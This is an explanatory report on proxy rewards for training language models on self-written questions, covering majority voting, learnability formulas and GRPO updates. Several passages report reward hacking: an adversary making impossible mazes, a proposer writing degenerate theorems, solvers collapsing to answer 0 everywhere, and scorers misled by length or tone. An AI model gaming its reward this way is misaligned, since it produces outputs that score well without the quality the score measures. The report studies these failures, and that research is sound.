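# Proxy rewards for training questions that language models write themselves: majority vote, learnability, preference scores and gradients

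## How a language model trains on questions it writes itself

Language models learn to reason partly by practice. A model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This kind of reinforcement learning has improved performance in mathematics and programming a good deal, but it uses up problems. The problems also have to be of roughly the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

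In asymmetric self-play, one copy of a language model, the proposer, writes training questions, and another copy, the solver, learns by answering them. It is called asymmetric because the two copies have different tasks, unlike self-play in chess or Go, where both sides play the same game and try to win it. The solver is rewarded for correct answers. The proposer's reward is harder to define, because a good question is one that the solver improves by practising on, and nobody can tell that from a new question alone. Researchers therefore reward the proposer using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for improvement. The proxy may be how much the solver's answers agree, how often the solver succeeds, the score another model gives, or how the question changes the solver's parameters.

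### One round of the loop

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, run the loop on formal mathematics. Their version is a clear example because software checks the answers. The problems are written in Lean, a programming language in which a proof is code that the compiler accepts or rejects. The aim is to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems.

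Each round starts with the theorems that the solver has not yet proved. For each one, the proposer is given the theorem as a prompt and writes a related theorem that should be easier. The solver then writes eight proofs for every theorem, old and new, and Lean marks each proof 1 if it is valid and 0 if not. A theorem's solve rate, *p*, is the share of its proofs that are valid.

Training then raises the probability that the solver writes the accepted proofs, but only for theorems with a solve rate of one half or less, to concentrate practice on the hard ones. The proposer gets a reward for each theorem it wrote. The reward is zero if all eight proofs failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30 per cent of the round, and otherwise it is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the solve rate. Another copy of the model scores the theorem for relevance and clarity, and that score multiplies the reward. A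 new theorem that the solver proved in two of eight tries therefore earns 0.75 before the multiplication. Training makes the proposer more likely to write theorems like the well-rewarded ones, and then the next round begins. Bailey and colleagues ran about 200 rounds.

Other systems vary nearly every part of this setup. One set of weights can fill both roles under different prompts. Absolute Zero and R-Zero use no target problems and give the proposer no seed data. When no program can check the answers, some systems treat the answer that most samples agree on as correct. This answer is called a pseudo-label.

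### From marks to an update

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. For any finished answer, we can use calculus to find the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more probable. A policy-gradient method samples some answers, multiplies each answer's direction by a number that reflects how good the answer was, and moves the parameters in the direction of the sum. The "policy" is the rule that picks the next action, which here is the model itself.

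That number could simply be the reward. Subtracting a baseline works better, a baseline being roughly the reward one would have expected anyway: the average direction stays the same and the noise shrinks. Many older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out, drops the critic, typically a network as large as the model, and takes the average score of the group of attempts instead. Each attempt's multiplier, its *advantage*, is

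A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the attempt's reward, μ the mean reward of the group and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take eight attempts at one question, two of them correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update pushes towards the two successes and away from the six failures. Now suppose all eight are correct. The mean is 1, every attempt sits exactly on it, and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight fail. There is no success to move towards in one case and no failure to move away from in the other, and the question has no effect on the solver at all. (Some versions of the method add a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. As *ExTra* (2026) points out, that penalty still acts on a unanimous group, but the reward contributes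 nothing.)

Bay and Yearick (2026) give an exact formula for the update in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With right-or-wrong rewards and *k* successes among *G* attempts, the update for one question is σ times the difference between the average direction of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones, where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. For eight attempts, σ is 0.5 when half succeed, 0.33 when one succeeds, and 0 when all succeed or all fail. In a variant of the method that doesn't divide by σ, the multiplier is σ², which changes the weighting between questions but is still zero when all attempts succeed or all fail.

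These silent groups are common. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the *G* attempts all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, a question that the solver gets right half the time produces a silent group less than 1 per cent of the time, while a question that it gets right one time in twenty does so about two times in three. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be silent.

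*DAPO* (2025) discards groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, then samples more problems until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that when every problem gets the same number of attempts, this filter tends to discard both very hard and very easy problems, leaving only a narrow band in the middle for training. It instead makes more attempts at the harder problems. If the solver answers a question correctly one time in twenty, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is only about 4 per cent. Whether a question teaches anything therefore depends on the solver and the number of attempts as well as on the question.

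When a question splits the group, the solver's parameters are sure to change, but the change may not be useful. Splitting the group is therefore not enough reason to reward the proposer, even though *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a natural curriculum because it learns only from questions at the edge of the solver's ability.

### Valid, correct, worth training on

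Papers on self-play often conflate three issues: whether a proposed question is valid (well posed, with an answer), which answer is correct, and whether the question is worth training this solver on at this moment.

Two questions from a proposer that Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* show that validity, correctness and usefulness for training are different properties. One asks for the value of x in the equation f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1) and gives 2 as the answer. The question doesn't specify a value for f(x), so it is invalid and no answer could be correct. The other asks for the roots of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 and gives 2, 3 and 1. This question is valid and its answer is correct. Whether it is worth training on depends on the solver, since a model that factorises such polynomials every time gets a silent group. A judge (another language model,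 prompted to assess the questions) found that 63 per cent of the questions this system kept were well posed and only 32.8 per cent had a fully correct solution, but training on them still helped the solver.

A verifier, meaning a program that decides whether an answer is correct, can only partly check whether a question is valid. Lean, for example, can check a proof and reject text that does not parse as a theorem. But a false theorem also parses and can never be proved, so eight failed attempts may mean that the theorem is false or only that it is hard. Bailey and colleagues had this problem with their own target theorems. They drew 5,000 theorems that software had translated from ordinary mathematics and asked another language model, GPT-5 mini, to identify those that a faulty translation had made unprovable. Removing these left 3,323.

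A Python interpreter checks validity better, but only for questions that ask what a given program returns. If the program runs and always returns the same result, running it shows that an answer exists and what it is. For a word problem in plain English, there is usually no such tool. A program can compare the solver's answer with the proposer's, but the proposer may be wrong, or its question may be nonsense. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed self-play studies by field and found them concentrated where a program can check answers. The lack of such tools in other fields probably explains much of this concentration.

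Even in the domains with the best verification, the proposer's reward has to estimate whether a question is worth training on, because Lean and Python don't measure this.

### Earlier work with agents and mazes

Researchers had one learner set tasks for another before they applied the idea to language models, and the early versions could guarantee that the tasks were valid in ways that are not possible with text.

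In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) gave a single simulated agent two minds, Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by moving through the environment, changing things and stopping. Bob must then either undo what she did or, after a reset, repeat it. Bob's reward is −γt_B, where t_B is the time he takes and γ is a scaling constant. Alice's reward is γ·max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A is her own time, so it rises when Bob is slow and falls when she takes longer herself. If Bob fails, t_B is set to the time that remained in the episode. Alice therefore gets more reward for a short task that Bob fails than for a long one, and does best by setting the simplest task he cannot yet do.

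In this arrangement, Alice shows that a task is possible by doing it, and the environment determines whether Bob succeeded. Validity and correctness need no separate check, so the reward only has to favour tasks of the right difficulty. The method is limited to environments that Bob can reverse or the experimenter can reset. An experiment in a 25-step corridor suggests that the proposer has to learn too. An Alice who moved at random helped Bob early on but held him back later, because her random moves never gave him a long journey to practise.

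A proposer that designs the environment itself loses this guarantee. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to lay out mazes for a navigating agent. When the adversary was rewarded for the agent's failure, it walled off the goal. They then added a second agent, allied with the adversary, and changed the adversary's reward to the *regret*, the second agent's score minus the first's. Both agents score the same in an impossible maze, so the adversary receives no reward and has to find mazes that one agent can solve and the other cannot. On a hand-designed labyrinth that no agent had trained on, agents trained with regret succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for those trained with the failure-rewarded adversary and none for those trained on random layouts. On a harder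 maze, agents trained with regret succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the others in none.

In *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) defined the requirements separately. A goal is *valid* if some possible agent could reach it, and its *feasibility* is the probability that the present agent will. *Coverage* is the variety of the goals. They trained their goal-setter on all three at once, with a separate network that learned to predict feasibility from the agent's results. They also noted that the list was incomplete, because teaching a self-driving car to do flips would be difficult and novel, but nobody would want it. Where they knew which tasks they ultimately cared about, they added a term to the setter's training objective that steered its goals towards those tasks.

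Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, measured a task's worth more directly, by rewarding learning progress. Their system did not write new tasks. An algorithm repeatedly chose one from a fixed set and was rewarded for how much the network had just learned, by some measure. One measure, close to the ideal, was the drop in error on a sample of the target task after a training step on the chosen task. It was noisy, and there was little to detect early in training because the network could not yet improve on the target task at all. Another measure, the drop in error on the same example the network had just trained on, required less computation and performed most consistently in ordinary training.

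A good curriculum could make a large difference in these experiments. On a task of copying sequences, training on the target alone failed completely, and choosing tasks with the best signal reached the target about twice as fast as choosing them uniformly at random. Still, Graves and colleagues called uniform choice "a surprisingly strong benchmark". Their results are the earliest evidence in this report that a proxy can work better in practice than the quantity it stands in for, though they come from small networks, a fixed set of tasks, and progress measured over single steps.

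### Why improvement is expensive to reward

With a proposer that writes its own questions, the direct objective looks like this:

choose φ to maximise the average of R(θ′), where θ′ = Train(θ, X) and X ~ proposer(φ)

Here φ stands for the proposer's parameters and θ for the solver's, X is a set of questions that the proposer writes, and R is the trained solver's performance on the problems one cares about. The difficulty is that Train is itself an optimisation inside the optimisation of the proposer. To learn how good a set of questions is, one has to train a solver on it and test the result, and then repeat this after every small change to the proposer.

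One could differentiate through the inner training to compute how the solver's final performance would change if the questions changed. That means tracing the effect through every update to the solver, which becomes intractable as the number of updates grows. The alternative is to treat the inner training as a black box and reward the proposer with the change in the solver's test performance after training. Sundaram and colleagues do this in their system, SOAR, but it takes a lot of computation. For each candidate set of 64 questions, SOAR trains four separate copies of the solver for ten updates each, tests them on real problems, and averages the results because a single run is too noisy. The reward is for the whole set, so it doesn't distinguish useful questions from useless ones.

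Proxies avoid nearly all of this computation. The solver already has to attempt each question several times to learn from it, so measuring its solve rate and the agreement among its answers takes almost no extra compute. A score from another model takes one more pass. Gradients take more compute, but still far less than training several solvers to see the results.

### What can go wrong with a stand-in

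Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Difficulty may track usefulness quite well among questions that people wrote for teaching, but it may not among questions from a proposer trained heavily to write difficult ones. In reinforcement learning, this problem is called reward hacking. Training finds outputs that score highly but lack the quality the score was meant to measure, and this requires no intent. The adversary that walled off the goal, described earlier, is an example.

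Even with a sound verifier, a proposer can write degenerate questions, which earn the reward but teach nothing useful. When Bailey and colleagues removed the scores for relevance and clarity and rewarded only the solve rate, over 80 per cent of the proposer's theorems ended up with conclusions of the form "this or that or that", and the conclusions grew long and tangled. Lean had checked every proof, the solve rates were real, and the theorems had the intermediate difficulty that earned the reward, but they did not help the solver with the problems it was meant to solve.

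If another model makes the decision, that model's judgment becomes the weak point. Yu and colleagues tested nine potential scorers on 150 cases where length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Some were prompted judges and others were reward models (models trained on preference comparisons to assess responses). Without a written rubric, their average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 per cent. Rubrics raised it to between 64 and 84 per cent, which still leaves many errors for a proposer to exploit.

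Sundaram and colleagues sort the proxies in recent language-model work into four families.

| Proxy reward | What it measures | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | How far the sampled answers agree | Several attempts per question; answers that a program can compare | Whether the common answer is right |
| Learnability | The solve rate, with no reward for questions always or never solved | Several attempts; marks from a verifier or from pseudo-labels | Whether the question has anything to do with the problems one cares about |
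| Preference score | A reward model's or judge's rating of a question or an answer | A trained reward model or a prompted judge | Flaws that the scorer overlooks; what the solver would learn |
| Gradient | The size of the update a question causes, or its direction | Access to the solver's gradients; for direction, also some target problems | For size, whether the update helps; for direction, effects beyond a small step |

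## Majority vote: taking the most common answer as correct

When no program can check answers, the simplest substitute for a verifier is a majority vote over the solver's own answers. The solver answers the same question *N* times, and a short program extracts the final answer from each attempt and counts how often each one occurs. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Attempts that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training then proceeds as it would with a verifier.

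The same count can reward the proposer. The share of attempts that match the pseudo-label is used as the solve rate, and R-Zero's proposer, for example, gets the highest reward when that share is about half. The proposer could supply the answer instead of the vote, but Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, point out that when the two roles share one set of weights, as they often do, there is no reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's.

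Majority voting works only when a program can compare the answers, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't suit essays, or proofs, where the steps matter more than the last line.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the solver makes five independent attempts, each right with probability *p*. The vote is right when at least three attempts are:

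P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With *p* = 0.6 the terms come to 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when *p* = 0.4. With 65 attempts, these figures become about 95 and 5 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the vote's accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the number of attempts grows if *p* is above one half, while more attempts make the pseudo-label less likely to be correct if *p* is below one half.

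This calculation assumes that every attempt at every question has the same chance of success. In practice a model's errors go together: if it misremembers a formula, it will probably do so on all five attempts. Take a solver that is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but 90 per cent of the time on the easier half of the questions and 30 per cent on the harder half. The vote is right on 99 per cent of the easier questions and 16 per cent of the harder ones. That averages 58 per cent, slightly worse than a single attempt. If the solver were always right on six questions in ten and always wrong on the other four, a thousand votes would be no better than one. (A unanimous wrong answer at least does no harm, because it makes a silent group. The damage comes from wrong answers that are popular without being unanimous.)

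Majority vote can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong, if the errors are scattered. Most mathematics questions have many possible wrong answers, and the right answer only has to be more common than each of them. If the solver is right 30 per cent of the time and its errors fall evenly on ten numbers, in 64 attempts the right answer gets about 19 votes and each wrong one gets four or five.

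A wrong pseudo-label also does less harm when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the true answer is 12 and eight attempts give 7, 7, 12, 3, 5, 9, 20 and 31. The vote picks 7, so the two attempts that gave 7 wrongly earn a 1 and the correct attempt wrongly earns a 0, but the other five earn the 0 they should. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call this a "lucky hit". On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, they found that the pseudo-label was right for only 37 per cent of the questions at the start of training, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Most attempts were wrong, and only 16.6 per cent of attempts gave the most common answer.

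The 92 per cent figure makes the method look better than it is, though. When two attempts in eight earn 1, GRPO gives each of those two three times the weight of each other attempt. The update therefore pushes the model hardest towards 7, which is wrong, and also pushes it away from 12. Because the few mistaken rewards are weighted most heavily, lucky hits alone can't explain why training on votes works.

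### Three systems that train on votes

Zuo and colleagues nevertheless got large gains from training on votes. They trained a model on its own votes for a test's questions, without using the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The model wrote 64 solutions to each question, the most common answer became the pseudo-label, and GRPO trained on 32 of the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba with extra training in mathematics, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

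Training on votes raised the model's accuracy above that of its original majority votes on every test the group tried, so it did more than teach the model to give its majority answer every time. On MATH-500, accuracy rose almost as fast as in a run that trained on the test's true answers. The gains were smaller on harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45 points on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and 17 on the hardest.

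These experiments used questions written by people, whereas in *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) the model wrote most of its own. SeRL started with 500 problems from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, and prompted the model with examples to write more. It filters the questions but doesn't use a reward to train the model to write them. The filters discard near-copies of earlier questions, questions that refer to pictures, very long or short ones, and those where too many or too few of the model's answers agree. Three rounds of training raised the MATH-500 score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, from 47.6 to 52.6 per cent. Training the original model for one round on 7,500 MATH problems with their true answers raised its score to 49.7 per cent.

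That comparison is between three rounds and one. Fang and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, with a single round on the same MATH problems and only the source of the rewards changed. Voting reached 49.8 per cent and true answers reached 49.7. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the figures were 75.4 and 74.8, but that model started at 74.2, so neither reward improved it much. These results are fairly good evidence that votes can replace labels for one round on problems of moderate difficulty. The evidence for repeated rounds is weaker, because the majority answer supplies the labels and its accuracy on MATH-500 did not keep rising from round to round.

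Chen and colleagues train the proposer as well as the solver. They give the proposer no example questions, only a prompt that names a topic, such as arithmetic or algebra word problems. The proposer writes a question, the solver answers it several times, and the majority vote sets the solver's rewards. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 otherwise, because identical answers suggest that the question is too easy and entirely different answers suggest that it is too hard. In the arithmetic runs, the questions grew harder with training, from 563 + 247 − 189 at the start to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 by step 20.

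Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 79.1 to 94.8 per cent on three-digit multiplication and from 44 to 60 per cent on a hundred linear-equation questions, averaged over three runs. A control run that rewarded answer format reached 82.6 per cent on multiplication and 55.3 per cent on the equations. The vote therefore seems to account for most of the gain in multiplication but less than a third of the gain on the equations. The system also improved a coding model, but there the solver's reward came from unit tests that the proposer wrote, so that result isn't evidence about voting.

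A proposer with this reward can earn the maximum of 1 without writing a hard question. If a question is ambiguous and half the attempts read it one way and half the other, the answers split and the proposer gets the full reward. The solver then learns to prefer whichever reading happened to get more votes. This is more likely with word problems than with arithmetic, which is rarely ambiguous.

### Why wrong votes may cancel out

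*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) argues that the effect of majority-vote labels should be judged over a whole batch of questions, not one question at a time. It disputes the usual view that a vote shouldn't be able to correct a question the model mostly gets wrong, because it can only return the answer the model already favours. Training adds up the gradients from the whole batch and makes one update to parameters that all the questions share. The paper found that in batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the solver's output on that question. A wrong label therefore hardly affects its own question, and it does harm only if the errors from many wrong labels point in the same direction.

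The reasoning is about how arrows add. A hundred pushes of length 1 in unrelated directions sum to a push of length about 10, while a hundred in the same direction sum to 100. Wilson and colleagues compare the update from votes with the one that true answers would have given, and call the part that points off to the side *misdirection*. Its length relative to the true update, R, satisfies

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

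Here *B* is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong pseudo-label. The typical length of the sideways error on one question is s_e, and the typical length of a question's true gradient is s_g. The term ρ_e measures how much the errors point the same way across questions, and ρ_g measures this for the true gradients. A value of zero means no shared direction.

Suppose half the labels are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally long, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the measured value. If the errors share no direction, R is 0.29 with 256 questions and 0.10 with 2,560, and keeps falling as the batch grows. If the errors are as aligned with each other as the true gradients are, R is 0.54 with 256 questions and never falls below 0.5. So the proportion of wrong labels matters much less than whether the errors share a direction.

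Wilson and colleagues measured these gradients on five Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The errors from voting were about as unrelated to one another as the gradients from a random reward. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the cosine between the vote update and the true update was within about 0.01 of 1 on every model, where 1 means the directions are identical. The uncertainty is wider for the Llama models and reaches down to about 0.92. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. They estimate that the vote update still raised the chance of a right answer on 82 per cent of these.

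Their most direct test kept the share of wrong rewards fixed and changed only which solutions received them. One version flipped rewards at random, while the other penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine with the true update, random flips | Cosine with the true update, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.00 | 0.77 |
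| 20 per cent | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30 per cent | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The corrected estimate can exceed 1 by chance. Rewards that favour one kind of response everywhere also fell short. Self-certainty, which rewards the model for confident word-by-word predictions, reached 0.97 on this model after a correction for length and was as low as 0.76 on a Llama model.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the batch must be large enough for the true gradients' shared direction to dominate, which took roughly 40 to 70 questions on the models the researchers measured. Second, the labels should come from the current solver. When the researchers used votes from the untrained model instead, about as many labels were right, but the update delivered only 63 per cent of the true update, compared with 98 per cent using the current solver's votes. Third, the errors must be specific to individual questions,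 so the argument fails if misconceptions are widespread and, the researchers suggest, if the model goes over the same questions until the errors build up. The main comparison also leaves out questions that the solver always got right or always got wrong, because true answers give no update on them, although votes often do. Putting those questions back left the average direction about the same but raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75.

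Training on votes and training on true answers produced different models, even though the updates matched. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with votes and once with true answers. After 20 steps, accuracy on a single attempt at MATH-500 had risen by 24 points with votes and 26 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts, which was 74.7 per cent before training, rose to 77.2 per cent with votes and 84.5 per cent with true answers. A solver trained on votes in this way gives its most common answer more often, but its future pseudo-labels are not much better than before.

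### Collapse in longer training

In several experiments, performance fell after hundreds of steps of training on majority votes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on competition questions it had not seen. With MATH and with past AIME papers, training on votes matched the best scores from training on true answers. With the third collection, about 17,400 harder problems that accompanied the DAPO method, it kept pace at first, but scores peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while scores from training on true answers kept improving. Training on votes with MATH for more than two passes led to a similar fall.

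The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues observe that this policy maximises the reward, because a solver that gives every question the same answer always agrees with itself. Fang and colleagues saw the same collapse when they removed SeRL's filter on agreement. The model ended its solutions with 0, often after correct reasoning, and its MATH-500 score dropped to 11.6 per cent. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the majority-vote baseline also came to answer 0 after sound reasoning. Stopping training early prevents the worst of this collapse, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of questions with known answers.

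Majority voting can reinforce a wrong answer to a question. If 45 per cent of attempts give a wrong answer and 40 per cent give the right one, the vote will usually reward the wrong answer, which then becomes more common in the next round and wins more easily. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a given question, this process drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and proposes breaking it by checking answers with an outside tool, but the method can then no longer be described as verifier-free.

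In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on TTRL, analysed voting alongside rewards for confidence and concluded that all of these rewards sharpen the distribution of answers the model started with. Sharpening helps if the model's most common answers tend to be right before training begins, and fails badly if they don't. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell under every such reward, and the timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. They used the number of steps a model lasts before it collapses as a diagnostic, because it predicts how much the model would gain from ordinary training with true answers.

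In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found that the outcome depended on the starting model. They tried majority voting on 1,024 problems at a time, across several models and subjects. It helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in both science and mathematics, but the other models failed. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while in science, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Models rewarded for self-certainty did worse, collapsing in every setting.

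Wrong labels alone can't be the whole explanation. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. The Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70 per cent of the labels replaced. A plausible reason is that labels from a fixed answer key don't change with the solver's answers, as majority-vote labels do, so the solver can't raise its reward by answering 0 to everything.

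Rahman and colleagues trace the difference between models to whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. Llama models often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not justify them. A Llama model that had failed under majority voting improved with it after further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions. Training on final solutions without the reasoning did not help under voting, even after the extra mathematical text.

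### Whether the two sides conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how long training lasts. Wilson and colleagues ran 26 steps of 256 questions, or 6,656 questions in all. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions a step by default, so the decline they saw began after about 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The Wilson run, which gives the best evidence for voting, therefore stopped after about as many questions as it took for the other to begin failing. It already showed signs of trouble. The randomness of the model's output rose sharply after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse that part of the run. They also found that errors accumulated from step to step slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

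The batch argument also predicts the collapse. If the solver habitually answers 0, its error points in the same direction on every question, so no batch size removes it. On this reading, voting errors are mostly unrelated at first and become shared as the solver finds an answer that wins the vote on every question. Nobody has yet checked this by measuring the gradients throughout a collapse.

Other differences are harder to reconcile. He and colleagues treat voting as sharpening what the model already favours, while Wilson and colleagues hold that correct information passes from one question to another. The second view fits the evidence better over short runs. In Wilson and colleagues' vote-trained run, 13 of 66 hard test questions with a wrong majority answer gained a right one, about three times the rate expected by chance, even though the run had not trained on those questions. He and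 colleagues themselves report that models can improve on small sets of questions even when every initial majority is wrong.

The two groups also differ on which questions are safe. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied ones, while He and colleagues find that small, specialised sets prevent collapse. TTRL's best-known result came from 80 passes over the 30 AIME 2024 questions, which is fewer questions than the batch argument seems to need. Perhaps training on a small set makes the solver less likely to find one answer that works for all questions, but this is a guess.

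Results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct conflict. Zuo and colleagues trained it on the MATH-500 test questions themselves, and voting raised its score on them from 43.9 to 61.6 per cent. Fang and colleagues trained it on MATH and gained about two points. Rahman and colleagues found that the model stayed flat or got worse. They used a different collection of problems, spread evenly over difficulty levels, and the majority answer was probably wrong more often on the harder ones. No one has compared the three set-ups directly.

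In self-play, the proposer supplies new questions every round, which should help. But the proposer may share the solver's misconceptions, and it may settle into a few kinds of question. Either would make the errors tend in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of existing problems, so their measurements don't cover self-play.

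## Learnability: rewarding questions the model sometimes solves

Majority voting determines which answers the solver should give more often, but the proposer also needs a reward for its questions. Many recent self-play systems use a learnability reward based on the solve rate *p*.

There is a good case for the learnability reward. It takes little compute, and it gives no reward for questions whose sampled answers would all score the same and so teach the solver nothing. It also stops rewarding a kind of question once the solver has mastered it, so the proposer has to find another.

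### Three formulas

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, pay the proposer for difficulty, as long as the solver succeeds at least once:

r = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and r = 0 otherwise

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, pay most for even odds:

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

This reward rises linearly from 0 at *p* = 0 to 1 at *p* = ½, then falls back to 0 at *p* = 1. A third candidate is *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a right-or-wrong mark, which measures how unpredictable an attempt's outcome is.

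| Successes in 8 attempts | Difficulty, 1 − p | Even odds (R-Zero) | Variance, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.109 |

Rewards are best compared within a column, because training rescales the proposer's rewards. The first formula gives seven times as much reward for one success as for seven, and the most for nearly impossible questions. The other two give the same reward for one success as for seven, and peak at four. R-Zero's formula drops faster from that peak, giving a question solved once in eight attempts 25 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 44 per cent under the variance.

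In practice the first formula is less extreme than it looks, because the system only sees a few attempts. A question with a true solve rate of 1 per cent will usually fail all eight and earn nothing. For a true solve rate *p* and *n* attempts, the average payment is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, this average peaks at 0.65, at a solve rate of about 26 per cent. It is 0.07 at a solve rate of 1 per cent, 0.53 at 12.5 per cent and 0.50 at 50 per cent. With 64 attempts, the peak moves down to a solve rate of about 6 per cent. So using more attempts to estimate the solve rate means the same formula gives its highest reward to harder questions.

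### Why even odds look best

The usual argument for even odds comes from asking how hard a question pushes the solver. Suppose the solver has a single adjustable number θ, its skill minus the question's difficulty, and answers correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that is steepest in the middle. In a policy-gradient update, each attempt's advantage multiplies the rate at which its log-probability rises with θ. For a correct attempt the rate is 1 − p, and for a wrong one it is −p. With the average reward *p* as the baseline, the advantages are also 1 − p and −p. Correct attempts occur with probability *p* and wrong ones with probability 1 − p, so the average update is

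p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is also the slope of the curve. Each success changes the model more when the question is harder, but successes are also rarer, so the model learns little from very hard or very easy questions.

GRPO divides the advantages by their standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the fraction of attempts that solve the question. This changes the size of the update from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)). Both are largest at *p* = ½. A question solved one time in eight gives 44 per cent of the maximum update without the division and 66 per cent with it.

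A silent group, in which every attempt gets the same result, is also less likely when the solver succeeds half the time than when it succeeds one time in eight. Eight attempts give mixed results 99 per cent of the time in the first case, but only 66 per cent in the second.

In Bay and Yearick's formula, though, the update also depends on the difference between the average directions of right and wrong answers. The logistic model has a single parameter, so that difference is always 1. In a real model it varies in length and direction from question to question, and the solve rate doesn't measure it.

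Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They treat the distance between the present solver and the best possible one as a measure of how much there is to learn, and cite a lower bound on it:

distance ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β controls how strongly training discourages large changes. The lower bound is highest when the model has a 50% chance of solving the question. But the distance itself can be greatest at a different chance of success, because the bound only sets a minimum.

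The best solver is commonly defined as the one that maximizes reward minus β times its distance from the present solver. The divergence then equals log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β, where p is the solve rate. When β is large, this is close to the variance formula and peaks near even odds. When β is 0.1, it peaks at a solve rate of about 10 per cent, and the variance formula is no longer a valid bound. The argument therefore supports even odds when training makes small changes, and harder questions when training can change the solver a lot.

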